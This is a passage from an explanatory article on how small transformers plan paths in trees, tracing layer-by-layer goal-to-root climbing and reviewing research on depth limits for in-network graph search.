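### Climbing a tree from the goal

The second network is much closer to a language model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, trained to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root. The model then writes the path from the root to the goal, one node per token. After next-token training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of new trees.

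As on the path-star task, the model has to identify the branch that leads to the goal before it outputs its first step. It probably succeeds here because paths can also fork at later nodes, so copying the next edge is often not enough, and the later forks provide easier versions of the same problem to learn from.

A smaller tree shows how the model works. Its root is 7, and it has these branches:

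- 7 → 3 → 9 → 5 → 14
- 3 → 11
- 7 → 12 → 4

If the goal is 14, the model must choose between 3 and 12. In the first layer, an attention head copies each edge's starting node to the position of its end node, so the position for 14 now also holds 5. The same layer copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Each later layer finds the edge leading into the node just reached and adds that edge's starting node.

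| Layer | Edge used | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 14 |
| 2 | 5 → 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 → 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 → 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 → 3 | 7 |

The climb has reached the root through 3, so the model writes 3. In the next forward pass, it starts again from 14, at the position of the 3 it just wrote.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a strict form of patching. According to the account, the head in layer 3 adds the node two steps above the goal, and its output should depend on nothing else about the tree. They therefore replaced that output with the head's output on a different tree that had the same node in that position, and did the same for the other layers. On paths of up to five steps, the model performed almost as well as before, so the heads' outputs carry little that the model needs beyond these nodes.

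The tree model is trained to predict the next token, yet it has a known planning procedure, which seems inconsistent with the view that such models consider only the next token. It represents later nodes of the path and uses them to choose the next one. But the prompt supplies the goal, and only one path leads to it. To write the couplet about the carrot, Claude first had to choose "rabbit" as a suitable ending, and the tree task requires no such choice. The tree model also doesn't need to keep a plan from one token to the next, since it can repeat the climb up the tree at each step. Brinkmann and colleagues examined the mechanism in detail only for prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root.

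### When the tree is deeper than the network

The first layer prepares the edges and each later layer climbs one step, so a model with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ steps in this way, or five steps for a six-layer model. If the example tree continued below 14 with 14 → 8 → 2 → 15 and the goal were 15, five steps up would lead through 2, 8, 14 and 5 to 9. That isn't far enough to determine whether 9 lies below 3 or below 12.

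The model partly gets around this by climbing from several nodes at once. It uses positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. After layer 4, the last position would have climbed from node 15 to node 14. Another position that started at node 14 would have reached node 3 by then. One of the last two layers can join the two pieces to give the answer. Patching these extra positions had little or no effect on paths of up to five steps but a considerable effect on longer ones.

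For long paths, the model also has a method that takes less computation. It favours any child that has children of its own. At node 3, it favours node 9 over node 11, a dead end, without tracing the path.

Joining pieces in every layer would be far more efficient. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found small transformers that do something like this. The position for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. If node 1's set contains node 3 and node 3's set contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. The sets can double in size with each layer, although the trained models didn't always merge the largest sets available.

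Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a suitably built transformer with $k$ layers, for any $k$ of at least 3, can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps in a graph. That comes to 9 steps for six layers and 513 for twelve. Depth still limits how far a network can search in one pass, but the limit can be much higher than one step per layer.

Training may not find such a solution, and Ma and Sojoudi's proof about training covers only two-layer networks. In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't help.

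Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the limit on star-shaped graphs. They trained each model on paths of a single length, and only on the first step. A small transformer learned paths of three steps, and adding layers didn't raise this limit. The pretrained models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only test with examples in the prompt, reached seven without writing out any reasoning.

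Models seem to have more trouble finding the method than carrying it out. Those trained on five-step paths could handle up to eight steps, but those trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and Lindsey's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that newer models may go further.

The limit matters much less when a model can write down its intermediate steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the path backward from the goal before answering. After only 20 training updates, the models could solve graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way. It writes the path from the goal up to the root, then writes it again in reverse.
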